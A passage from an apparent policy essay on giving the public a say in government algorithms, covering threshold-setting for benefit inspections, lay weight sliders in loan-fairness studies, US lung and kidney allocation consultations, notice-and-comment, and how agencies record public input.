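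If the panel thinks that migration background should not count, whatever the facts are, it could remove the factor or limit the share of inspections that fall on any one group. Either would be better than using the slider. A limit leaves the risk estimates accurate, so everyone can see how many wrong claims the city misses by spreading inspections more evenly across groups.

### Where to set the threshold

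The weights on errors determine the threshold. Suppose the city can inspect as many people as it likes. Let *h* be the harm of inspecting someone whose claim is correct, *m* the harm of missing a wrong claim, and *p* the probability that a particular claim is wrong. Inspecting the claimant causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *h*, and leaving her alone causes an expected harm of *p* × *m*. The city should therefore inspect her if

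*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

which is the same as

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *m*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If missing a wrong claim is five times as bad as a needless inspection, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. The table shows how different judgments would affect the 1,000 claimants.

| Harm of a missed wrong claim | Threshold | Inspections | Wrong claims found | People with correct claims inspected |
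|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a needless inspection | 16.7% | 400 | 76 | 324 |
| 8 times | 11.1% | 500 | 91 | 409 |
| 12 times | 7.7% | 600 | 100 | 500 |

A panel can make this choice without the algebra. Someone could ask its members, "What is the largest number of people with correct claims you would disturb to find one more wrong claim?" If they answer "five", the threshold is one in six.

The formula can also give the ratio implied by a number of inspections. A city that freely chose to make 500 inspections would be acting as if a missed wrong claim were between 5.7 and 10.1 times as bad as a needless inspection. In practice, the figure of 500 probably comes from a staffing budget, and nobody may ever have considered the ratio. Calculating it gives the panel something definite to accept or reject. But while the limit of 500 remains, a panel that chose a ratio of 12 would get no more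 inspections than one that chose 8.

The derivation assumes that an inspection finds any error in a case, and it ignores staff costs. It also treats all missed errors as equally bad. If some are worse than others, the weights affect the order of inspections as well as their number. Inspectors might check a case with a 9% chance of an underpayment that leaves a family short of food before one with a 15% chance of a small overpayment.

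### Trading one goal against another

Some agencies have to decide who receives a benefit first. Suppose doctors rate two patients from 0 to 1 on the urgency of their condition and on how much they would gain from a transplant. Anna scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.4 for gain, while Ben scores 0.5 and 0.7. If urgency counts twice as much as gain, Anna has 2.2 points and Ben has 1.7. If gain counts twice as much as urgency, Ben leads 1.9 to 1.7.

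Doctors can check the ratings against survival records, but they can't use those records to decide which goal deserves the double weight. For its new lung rules, UNOS, the US transplant network's contractor at the time, wanted a model that would separate clinical decisions from ethical ones. That separation helps a lay panel by identifying the part of the formula where medical training gives nobody special authority.

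A weight has no meaning without the scale it applies to. Researchers estimated that the old rules for distributing donor lungs gave 81% of the weight to the distance between donor and patient. According to Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, this figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and less extreme distances give a much lower weight. People who are asked how much distance should count therefore need to know which distances are being compared.

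### When new weights change the result

How much a change in weights matters depends on how closely the things being weighed go together. Take two factors, *x* and *y*, and standardise them, which means rescaling both so that they have an average of 0 and the same spread. The old score is 2*x* + *y*. The panel reverses the weights, so the new score is *x* + 2*y*. If *r* is the correlation between the two factors, the correlation between the old and new scores is

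(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

The table applies this to 1,000 people, of whom the agency inspects the 500 with the highest scores. The last column assumes that both factors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between the factors | Correlation between old and new scores | People replaced among the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | about 60 |
| 0 | 0.80 | about 100 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | about 165 |

When the factors tend to rise together, almost nine out of ten people on the list stay on it even if the weights are reversed. Someone who scores highly on one factor usually scores highly on the other, so it makes little difference which one counts double.

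*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compares predictions by experts, such as clinicians diagnosing patients, with simple formulas that add up the same information. Formulas that gave every standardised factor equal weight predicted outcomes better than the experts did. So did formulas with random weights, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. Dawes argued that the skill lies mostly in choosing the factors and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

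This result weakens an objection to lay control, because it suggests that people can often choose crude weights without making the predictions much worse. But for the same reason, their choice often makes little difference to who is inspected. An agency could offer a dozen sliders for overlapping factors, honour every setting, and still visit nearly the same households. People would have more influence if they could choose the factors, the target or the threshold.

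Goals are more likely to conflict with each other. One participant in a US consultation on lung transplants pointed out that less acutely ill patients tend to have better long-term outcomes. Where urgency and benefit conflict like this, reversing their weights reorders much of the list. Weights on goals are therefore more suitable for lay people to set and more likely to have an effect.

A slider gives people control only if moving it changes how the agency treats somebody. The agency can check this by reporting how many people each setting adds to or removes from the list, and which groups they belong to. It should also fix the scales and the refitting method before the panel starts, because changing either later could undo the panel's choices.

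### Sliders in the hands of lay users

Researchers have tested sliders on loan decisions, though only in simulations. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2021), Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues gave 388 people 20 minutes with a model that accepted or rejected loan applications. The researchers had fitted the model, a logistic regression with 26 factors, to a financial firm's records. Participants could see the weights, compare applicants, mark decisions as unfair and suggest new weights for individual applications, but they could not see what their changes would do.

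The model accepted foreigners 0.718 times as often as citizens. In the US, a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of discrimination. Of the 388 participants, 230 changed weights, on average for about four of the 300 applications. When the researchers combined all the changes, the ratio rose to 0.814.

The researchers also built a separate model from each person's average weights, with much less encouraging results. Exactly half of the 230 people improved the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and the other half worsened it, to 0.63. Moving the sliders at random might have produced a similar split. The two halves differed in the weight they gave to factors such as credit risk and the type of loan, but not clearly in the weight they gave to nationality. People can therefore change how a model treats foreigners without moving the slider for nationality, and perhaps without intending to.

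Even the combined result is not clearly an improvement. The researchers averaged the suggestions for each application separately and kept the original weights where nobody had suggested new ones, so different applicants faced different formulas. A bank that did this openly would have trouble explaining why income counted more for one customer than for another. The ratio also rises if the model rejects more citizens, and 58% of the marks for unfairness were on applications from citizens whom the model had accepted. Nakao and colleagues do not report how accurate the model was after the changes. More than half of the participants had experience of programming, AI or statistics, so they were not typical lay people.

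The follow-up, *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023), examined accuracy and several measures of fairness. It used a public set of loan records and a more complex model, built from many small decision trees. In a first study, 58 people without a background in AI labelled decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 of them also changed weights, again without seeing the effects. Combining their labels and weights reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 65.5% and slightly narrowed the gaps in acceptance between groups defined by gender, age and marital status.

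In a second study, 66 people could see how each change affected the fairness of their own version of the model, and could undo their latest change. This time, the researchers did not screen out people with AI experience. The table shows the results of combining everyone's feedback. Each ratio is the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

| Measure | Original model | After combined labels | After combined labels and weights |
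|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Ratio for gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ratio for marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ratio for age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

With the weights included, accuracy fell and all three ratios got worse. The model made 19 more mistakes in 1,000 test cases, some of which could be chance, but the ratio for age fell sharply. The participants' separate models had changed much less on average, with a ratio for gender of 0.84. Each participant had watched the effects on only one model, and nobody had watched them on the combined one. An agency that collects weights from many people should therefore test the combination before using it and show the participants the result.

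The type of model may also have reduced the sliders' effect. In a formula like the invented city's, doubling a weight doubles the factor's contribution. In XGBoost, the software used here, feature weights affect how likely the program is to consider a factor while it builds the trees, so doubling a weight does not simply double the factor's contribution. Participants had no practical way of knowing this. They also found the task mentally demanding, and 17 of the 66 complained of too much information or too little time.

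A worse ratio doesn't prove that a participant made a mistake. When Taka and colleagues asked the 66 participants what fairness meant to them, the most popular answer was that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them. The ratios don't measure this. In the first study, the weight that most people changed was for car ownership, which they reduced by 63% on average. They may have thought a car irrelevant to whether someone can repay a loan, and the statistics for gender and age cannot show whether they were right. The researchers suggest that developers might identify and ignore people who give bad feedback. A public agency should be very reluctant to do so, because it would first have to choose the standard of fairness that the participants were supposed to help it find.

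### The appeal of slight control

Many participants in the study by Nakao and colleagues said they liked being able to suggest changes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied this preference in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). The participants were paid for accurate forecasts, such as predictions of students' test scores, and could choose between their own judgment and a statistical model they knew was imperfect. They were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they earned more as a result because the model usually forecast better than they did.

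People who could change a forecast by only a couple of percentile points were about as willing to use the model as people who could change it much more. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the result but not necessarily a lot. Being able to adjust forecasts also made people more satisfied and more inclined to think that the model forecast better than they did.

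This is a reason to offer control when people would otherwise reject a good tool and do worse without it. That might be true of a caseworker who ignores a useful risk score because she cannot question it. The reason does not extend to claimants, because they do not choose whether the city uses a model, and the forecast is about them.

The finding is mainly a warning for claimants, because if a little control satisfies people as much as a lot, their satisfaction does not show that they have any real power. The city could install the slider that halves the weight on migration background, still inspect the same 500 people, and truthfully report that satisfaction had risen. The groups that shared out goods in Lee's experiment could at least have chosen a different division. An agency should therefore judge a slider by the decisions it can change rather than by a survey of its users.

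### Who gets a kidney

The US transplant system has the longest record of patients and the public debating the weights on goals. David Robinson tells the story of its kidney rules in *Voices in the Code* (2022). In the early 2000s, an adult's priority for a kidney depended mainly on time on the waiting list. Doctors and analysts wanted to give more weight to benefit, which they measured in "life years from transplant", or how much longer a person could expect to live with a new kidney than without one.

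OPTN dates the work from 2004, when its board asked a committee to examine the idea. It held a public forum on the measure in Dallas in 2007 and published the concepts for comment in September 2008. Patient groups took part in another forum it held in Saint Louis in January 2009. Robinson recounts that the proposal would have saved many years of life by moving kidneys from older patients to younger ones, and that many people considered this unfair. The committee dropped it. Federal civil rights officials later objected to a different plan, which would have matched most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age.

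The rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. It offers the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of adults expected to live longest after a transplant, and leaves waiting time as the main consideration for the rest. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps people whose doctors were slow to put them on the list. Robinson finds the case hopeful, though he makes clear how few patients had the time and knowledge to take part. Patients and the public helped to defeat a weight that experts favoured, but they did not set one themselves, and it took ten years to agree on another.

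### How 196 people weighed the goals for lungs

For lungs, OPTN asked people for weights directly while it was replacing a system of fixed categories with one that adds up points. Each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 1 on each goal, OPTN multiplies the ratings by the weights, and the candidate with the highest total gets the first offer. Valapour explains in an article on the new score that OPTN can adjust the weights as the transplant community's values change.

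From August to early October 2020, anyone could take part in an online exercise based on the analytic hierarchy process, a method for turning comparisons into weights. The exercise showed two goals at a time and asked which mattered more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The method treats the answers as ratios, so someone who rates urgency at 3 against survival after the transplant gives urgency 75% of the weight the two goals share and survival 25%. Software then finds the weights that best fit all of a person's answers. Alcorn reports that 196 people took part and spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise, or about half a minute on each pair.

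Hospital professionals made up 44% of the participants and patients 31%, according to a meeting summary from OPTN (2020). But two-thirds of the patients had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Only 17%, about ten people, were waiting for an organ or related to someone who was. Many patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. When asked about the sample, OPTN staff replied that informed participation mattered more than the number of participants. That is reasonable for an exercise meant to start a discussion, but the sample is a weak basis for calling the result the patients' view.

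OPTN combined the answers in two ways. The first was a simple average, which gave every participant the same influence and so favoured the hospital professionals. The second gave equal influence to each of six groups: hospital professionals, patients, the general public, and three other kinds of professional. OPTN compared this second version with the existing rules. Weighting the groups equally reduced patients' share of the influence from 31% to 17% and gave the ten or so members of the general public the same total influence as the 86 hospital professionals. The professional groups together had about two-thirds of the influence under both methods.

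The committee of transplant specialists did the exercise too, and repeated it after studying the public results. The table compares the weights, in percent, with the rules that followed.

| Goal | Old rules (estimated) | Open exercise | Committee's final exercise | Rule from March 2023 | Rule since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
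| Patients who are hard to match | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patients under 18 | 4 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living donors | not counted | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Short distance from the donor | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The 2023 rule is closer overall to the open exercise than to the committee's weights, most clearly in how it balances urgency and survival. The committee gave urgency more than twice as much weight as survival, participants in the open exercise weighted the two about equally, and the final rule weights them equally. The rule also measures survival over five years. The exercise had asked about one-year survival, which some participants said was too short.

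The committee's discussions help explain how this could have happened. OPTN staff asked members to read the comments, compare their own answers with other people's, and explain the merits of views they did not share. They also used exchange rates, which show how much of one goal a candidate needs to make up for a disadvantage on another (OPTN, 2020). The committee then sent several sets of weights for simulation, one of which gave urgency and survival equal weight (OPTN, 2021). The open exercise may have prompted the committee to consider that option, though it might have done so anyway.

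Simulation determined at least one of the weights. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and UNOS tested many possible rules on data from past patients. In the simulations, more people died waiting when the weight on distance was above about 10%. Lower weights made lungs travel further and saved few additional lives. The committee chose 10%, which was also the figure from the open exercise.

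The team argues that people find it easier to debate outcomes than weights. It built a dashboard on which a user sets targets and an algorithm finds weights to meet them. In one example, the user asks for as few deaths as possible, a median organ journey of at most 200 nautical miles, and no fewer transplants for young children. The algorithm returns weights that reduce simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. This approach suits what is known about lay understanding much better than setting the weights with sliders. But the team built the dashboard for UNOS and the committee. The public, who had the least training, got the harder task of using a tool from OPTN (2021) to change the weights and watch the order of candidates change.

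Simulations have limits too. This one used data on patients from 2009 to 2011, and its results led the committee to keep the weight on blood type low. OPTN had to change the rule in September 2023, six months after it took effect, to help patients with blood type O. Still, the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* found that the new system's early results included more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival, although patients with blood type O remained at a disadvantage.

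### A change of weights from above

In November 2025, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and reduce all the others in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that lungs were increasingly going to patients out of the official order, and that the increase coincided with the 2023 rule. The board hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals at the top of each list would make the rule easier to follow. This is a serious reason, because the weights can't protect patients if the people who place the organs bypass the ranking.

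The board also replaced the scale for distance, so the change had a larger effect than the five-point increase alone. For example, two patients might differ only in urgency and location. One is at the donor's hospital and could expect to survive the next year without a transplant. The other is 1,000 nautical miles away. By OPTN's published formulas, the distant patient came first under the 2023 rule if she could expect to live for less than about 216 days of that year without new lungs. Under the new rule, the threshold is about 79 days.

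Most of the difference comes from the scale, which the percentages in the two rules don't show. A patient 1,000 nautical miles away used to lose 2.8 points. With the new weight and the old scale, the patient would have lost 4.2 points. With both the new weight and the new scale, the patient loses 11.3.

The board had not repeated the open exercise, and the 196 participants had no power to keep the rule they had influenced. In comments to OPTN in July 2026, after the new weights took effect, patients and a group of New York transplant professionals asked the board to restore the old ones. Several wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. Under the board's resolution, the new weights expire after 12 months unless the board adopts them permanently after public comment.

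Similar exercises for kidneys and pancreases took place in early 2022. HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the network, still describes the work on those weights as in process.

### Sharing out donated food

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a project that went further in letting participants shape the formula. Volunteers at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. The charity's staff had to decide which organisation should receive each donation. The researchers worked with food donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to build an algorithm for these decisions.

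Each participant made a personal model. They chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty in the area and how recently the organisation had received food. Software estimated weights from these choices. Participants could also write their own rules for giving points. They then compared how the two versions ranked real organisations and chose the one that better represented their views. Because the weights expressed priorities rather than predictions, participants could change them without overruling the facts.

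For every new donation, each participant's model ranks all the organisations and gives them points by rank, with the most for first place. The points are added up, a method known as the Borda count, and staff see the organisations with the highest totals and make the final choice. By combining rankings instead of averaging the weights, the researchers avoided a problem in the loan studies, where combining people's weights produced a model that none of them had seen or endorsed.

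The researchers also asked the participants how much each group's votes should count. The participants gave the most influence to the charity's staff and the least to the donors. This was a more open way to decide than using six equal groups, as in the lung exercise, although the people who would eat the food took part only through the organisations that served them.

When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed the food more fairly than the staff had. Building it also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. Nakao and colleagues suggest that their sliders might be used in such a process. A public agency would find the process harder to copy, because the charity was small, everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and an organisation that missed one delivery could receive the next. A benefits office has to weigh the interests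 of claimants against those of taxpayers, and a family that a child protection agency investigates by mistake cannot make up the loss later.

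## Public comment on a model

Many agencies will let residents comment on a formula, but few will let them set its weights. Public commentary is easier for people than choosing factors or weights. A claimant in the invented city can say, without proposing a number, that the records are wrong, that the city has picked the wrong aim, or that it should not score anybody. She also has less control, because the city still decides what the model looks like.

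### From a comment box to a duty to answer

The main forms of commentary differ in what the agency has to do and in what people can do if it ignores them.

| Form | What the agency must do | What people can do if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Open comment box | Accept the comment | Complain |
| Hearing | Listen, usually before it decides | Go to the press, or remember at the next election |
| Notice-and-comment | Publish a proposal, accept comments, and answer them in its reasons | Ask a court to review the decision |

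*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes extending notice-and-comment, a procedure from the US Administrative Procedure Act, to agencies' use of algorithms generally. As Green describes it, an agency that wants to create or change a regulation must tell the public what it proposes, accept and consider comments, and justify the final rule in light of them. Courts often check whether the agency responded. Some government algorithms that later did harm had not gone through this procedure.

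A right to speak requires the agency only to listen. Suppose a resident of the invented city points out that inspectors used to check migrants' files more thoroughly than other people's, so the records exaggerate the difference between the two groups. At a hearing, the city could move on without responding. If it had to answer, it would have to say whether she was right, and the only good way to find out is to audit a random sample of files. If the audit showed a strong enough bias, the city would find more wrong claims by dropping migration background from the model, so one comment could change the model even if nobody else made the same point.

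Another resident writes that migration background should not count, however well it predicts errors. The city can reply that it considered this view and thinks correcting errors matters more. Unless using the factor is unlawful, that reply may well be sufficient. A duty to answer therefore gives more power to people who find a mistake than to people who disagree about what is fair. This is a serious limit, because disagreement about values is one of the main reasons to give lay people a say.

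The duty still helps the second resident a little, because the city has to state its priorities in writing. That statement is part of the system-level justification that Pamuk asks for, and voters can hold the council to it later. The duty to publish a proposal helps both residents. Families in New York could not have commented on the child protection score before the city started using it, because most of them did not know it existed.

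### Green's case against relying on officials

Having an official look at every result may not be an adequate substitute for public review. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for this kind of human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that officials cannot reliably provide the intended protection.

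People tend to both trust and overrule algorithms when they should not. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards White defendants with the same score. Explanations did not solve the problem, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced people's deference to machines but did not remove it. Green thinks overseeing a model is inherently difficult. An agency adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

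Green finds the same confusion in the courts. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, and upheld one defendant's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. He replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

Green also complains that oversight shifts the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use such a system bear more responsibility than the officer who trusted it.

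The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites research in which hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many of the child protection tool's errors. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026), which is mainly about how agencies record public input, cites another study of the same staff. It found that the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and White children in how often the county followed up a report, and that the staff's judgment reduced the gap to 9%. Oversight can therefore work in some offices, but this doesn't undermine Green's more modest point that an agency should have to show that oversight works in its own.

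Green proposes two steps before an agency may use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. First, the agency writes a report to show that the algorithm is appropriate. He would rule out some uses altogether, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much the decision needs individual judgment and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted. If the need for judgment is low and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. If the need is high and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. The invented city would have to show that inspectors who see a score decide better than inspectors who don't.

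The agency then publishes the report and cannot go ahead until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it. For cities, Green proposes a process modeled on an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A department that wants surveillance technology must report on the technology's uses, effects and governance, and the city council then discusses the report at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a process similar to notice-and-comment.

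Elected councillors can refuse an algorithm under the Cambridge model, whereas under notice-and-comment the agency that wants the algorithm decides whether to adopt it. A dissatisfied commenter then has to persuade a court that the agency did not respond properly. Only the Cambridge model meets Green's own demand for approval.

Green also asks for experimental proof that officials can oversee an algorithm but offers none that public review would catch a bad one. He acknowledges that good public participation is an unsolved problem. This difference in standards is partly defensible because reviewers have a different task. An official has to spot the one wrong score among many right ones, with little to go on. Reviewers look at results for thousands of cases, where an error rate of 96% would be hard to miss. But they can do this only if the agency has run the tests and published the results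 honestly, so the second step depends heavily on the first.

### Legal duties in late 2026

US federal agencies work under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It replaced M-24-10, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that an agency using "high-impact" AI must provide channels for public feedback, test the system before use, and arrange independent review and human oversight. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still uses the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI and tells agencies to report each such use individually.

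This requirement for a feedback channel does not in itself oblige agencies to respond, so it may amount to little more than a comment box. Agencies can also waive the safeguards for particular systems. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that they must tell OMB about each waiver and disclose it publicly, which at least lets critics see where the safeguards do not apply. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to a county's child protection score or a city's benefit inspections.

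Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires most public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do to them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then notify a supervisory authority. The article does not require them to consult the affected groups, though the Act's preamble suggests that they might involve those groups' representatives. An agency could therefore write a thorough assessment without speaking to any claimants, and could list as a safeguard the kind of human oversight that Green distrusts.

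The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits.

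Lawmakers kept the assessments. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, reports pressure to weaken or remove them, and warns that agencies may now refer to their data protection assessments instead of covering the same ground again. If agencies rely on this too much, they might examine privacy and overlook, for example, unequal inspection rates. Another campaign group, ECNL, objects in its *AI Omnibus* that lawmakers made these changes without proper public consultation, which it calls a worrying precedent.

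Some local rules go much further. Under Oakland's surveillance equipment ordinance, in the 2021 version that Pandey and Saxena quote, the city council may approve a new technology only after considering the recommendation of the city's Privacy Advisory Commission. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are protected. Comment comes before the decision, and elected politicians must make a finding that people can dispute. But these ordinances deal with surveillance, and a benefits office that ranks claimants using its own files could argue that it has not acquired any surveillance technology.

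### Start times in Boston and sentencing in Pennsylvania

In Boston, consulting the public about an algorithm's goals did not prevent protests against its results. In 2017, the school district worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on an algorithm to set school start times. Families and staff had given their views, and the school committee had adopted aims that were easy to support: teenagers should start later to get more sleep, and young children should not finish late in the afternoon. In December, the district announced a timetable that would change the hours of about 85% of schools, with some primary schools starting at 7:15. Parents protested, and Green quotes one of their signs, "Families over Algorithms". The district withdrew the plan within weeks.

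The algorithm had done roughly what the district asked, but people had been able to comment only on its aims. Boston's buses serve several schools in turn, so a later start for one school usually means an earlier start for another. A parent could agree that teenagers should sleep longer without agreeing that her six-year-old should be at school by 7:15 to make it possible. Families also cared a great deal about how far the new hours would depart from the ones around which they had arranged their jobs and childcare, and the aims left this out. The district could not have discovered this by asking about the aims alone, but it could have done so by publishing several draft timetables, school by school, and asking for comments before choosing one.

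The protest was effective, but it was not a fair test of the plan. Withdrawing the plan kept the old timetable, which had been bad for many teenagers for years, though no announcement had ever prompted them to protest. Public comment on a proposal tends to favour people who would lose something over people who would gain, because those who would lose can see exactly what is at stake.

A 2010 Pennsylvania law required the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk assessment instrument for judges, which settled the main question before the public could discuss it. When the commission held hearings on its proposals in 2018, many witnesses opposed having any such instrument. The commission could change the design but could not repeal the law, and it adopted an instrument in September 2019. The adopted version identifies defendants about whom a judge might want more information before sentencing.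 An agency that holds a hearing in these circumstances should tell people at the start which of their requests it can grant, so that they don't bring the others to the wrong body.

### What agencies write down

Pandey and Saxena offer a more general explanation of why so many consultations leave a system unchanged. An agency can account only for the participation it has documented, and it usually chooses the categories in advance, such as the number of meetings, attendance, and feedback by theme. A request to encrypt the data fits these categories, but a demand not to build the system does not, nor does a statement that the system is one more injury in a long history of them. The agency can then truthfully report that it consulted people, even though its report omits the objections that would have restricted it most. They call this the legibility trap, an idea they take from James Scott,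 a political scientist who described how states simplify societies in order to administer them.

They looked for the trap in 22 documents: eight on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, seven on Detroit's Project Green Light, and seven on Oakland's surveillance rules. Most are official documents, such as contracts, evaluations and ordinances, and each case includes at least one document from a community organisation. For each document they asked who appears as a speaker, what words describe the public's contribution, what words justify the decision, and how prominently the public's views feature. They also noted what people had said elsewhere that the documents left out.

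In its published answers to common questions, Allegheny County wrote that community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project, but it did not report what anyone said at them. A separate evaluation lists the people the county counted as outside stakeholders, including service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents. According to the evaluation, attendees discussed whether the tool would collect new data, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. The county's ethical review concentrated on accuracy. None of the official documents addresses the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

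Comparing the texts gives useful evidence of what the county chose to put on record. It cannot show what people said in the meetings, because the documents contain no transcripts, or what officials thought afterwards. Officials may have missed the objection, heard it and dismissed it, or discussed it at length without writing anything down. It may have reached at least one person involved, since Pandey and Saxena take the objection from a 2019 study of affected families, and one of that study's authors, Rhema Vaithianathan, also led the county's 2017 report on the model's development. The lack of a recorded answer is bad for a family that wants one, whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the reason, since a better form for recording comments will not help if officials understood the objection and disagreed with it.

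In 2017, the Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition without public input or the council's approval, and connected the technology to Project Green Light, a network of cameras. Opponents organised for years. At a council meeting in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly White cities were banning it. A councillor who supported the contract said victims of crime wanted every available tool. The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the record turned a statement about racial injustice into one preference among others, which the council could outweigh.

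Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the document they analyse is a news report by the radio station WDET. A journalist chose the quotations and decided which to put side by side. The official minutes or a recording might show that councillors answered Petty, or that they ignored her completely. The 22 documents also include both a draft and the final version of the police department's 2019 policy on facial recognition. Comparing them was an obvious way to check whether opposition had changed the rules, but the findings don't include this comparison.

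Opponents in Detroit won a concession in 2021, when the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. The ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define for themselves, and Petty predicted that they would use it repeatedly. Pandey and Saxena treat the exception as another instance of the trap. It is also an ordinary political compromise, and the ordinance still gives residents a procedure that they did not have when the police signed the original contract, though this mainly helps people who will object to later systems.

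Oakland does best of the three. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: the council can refuse, the reviewing commission is independent of the police, the city has to show that a technology is worth its costs, and it must report every year. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. A duty to answer also does little if the people asking cannot get the information. In 2021, Secure Justice sued, claiming that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had asked for.

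Pandey and Saxena both coded all the documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. They report no measure of how often they agreed, because they hold that interpretive work should be judged in other ways. That is reasonable for a close reading of a few texts, but it means others can't easily check how much the theory shaped the results. The theory can also fit almost any outcome. If a council ignores its critics, the trap has worked; if a city passes a law that binds it, the city has partially escaped; and if officials then disobey the law, the trap has moved.

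To their credit, they say their argument would be refuted by a case in which designing a system together with the public made an agency accountable without outside legal authority. Boston is not quite such a case, because the parents protested instead of helping with the design, but they did stop a plan in weeks without an ordinance to support them. There were many of them, they could vote, and each could see in a published timetable what would happen to her own child. Few people who pass a police camera in Detroit will find out whether the software has compared their face with a suspect's. Legal authority probably matters most for people in that position, who have the least chance of making an agency back down in other ways.

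An agency could adopt several of their recommendations at little expense. For example, it could publish every demand that it not use a system, and its reply, instead of only counting meetings. If Allegheny County had done this, readers could now tell whether it had an answer to the families' objection.

### Who comments

*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people who speak at American council meetings are older than other residents and more likely to be White, male, educated and homeowners. Benefit claimants and families under investigation by a child protection agency are unlikely to be well represented among them.

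National consultations on AI draw a different but equally narrow group of respondents. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations, which covered general policy rather than a particular model. The table shows who responded.

| | Australia (2023) | United States (2024) | Colombia (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models with openly available weights | National plan for ethical AI |
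| Time to comment | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| From individuals | 36% of the 447 published | 74% | 1 response |
| Largest group of organisations | Firms | Firms | Universities |

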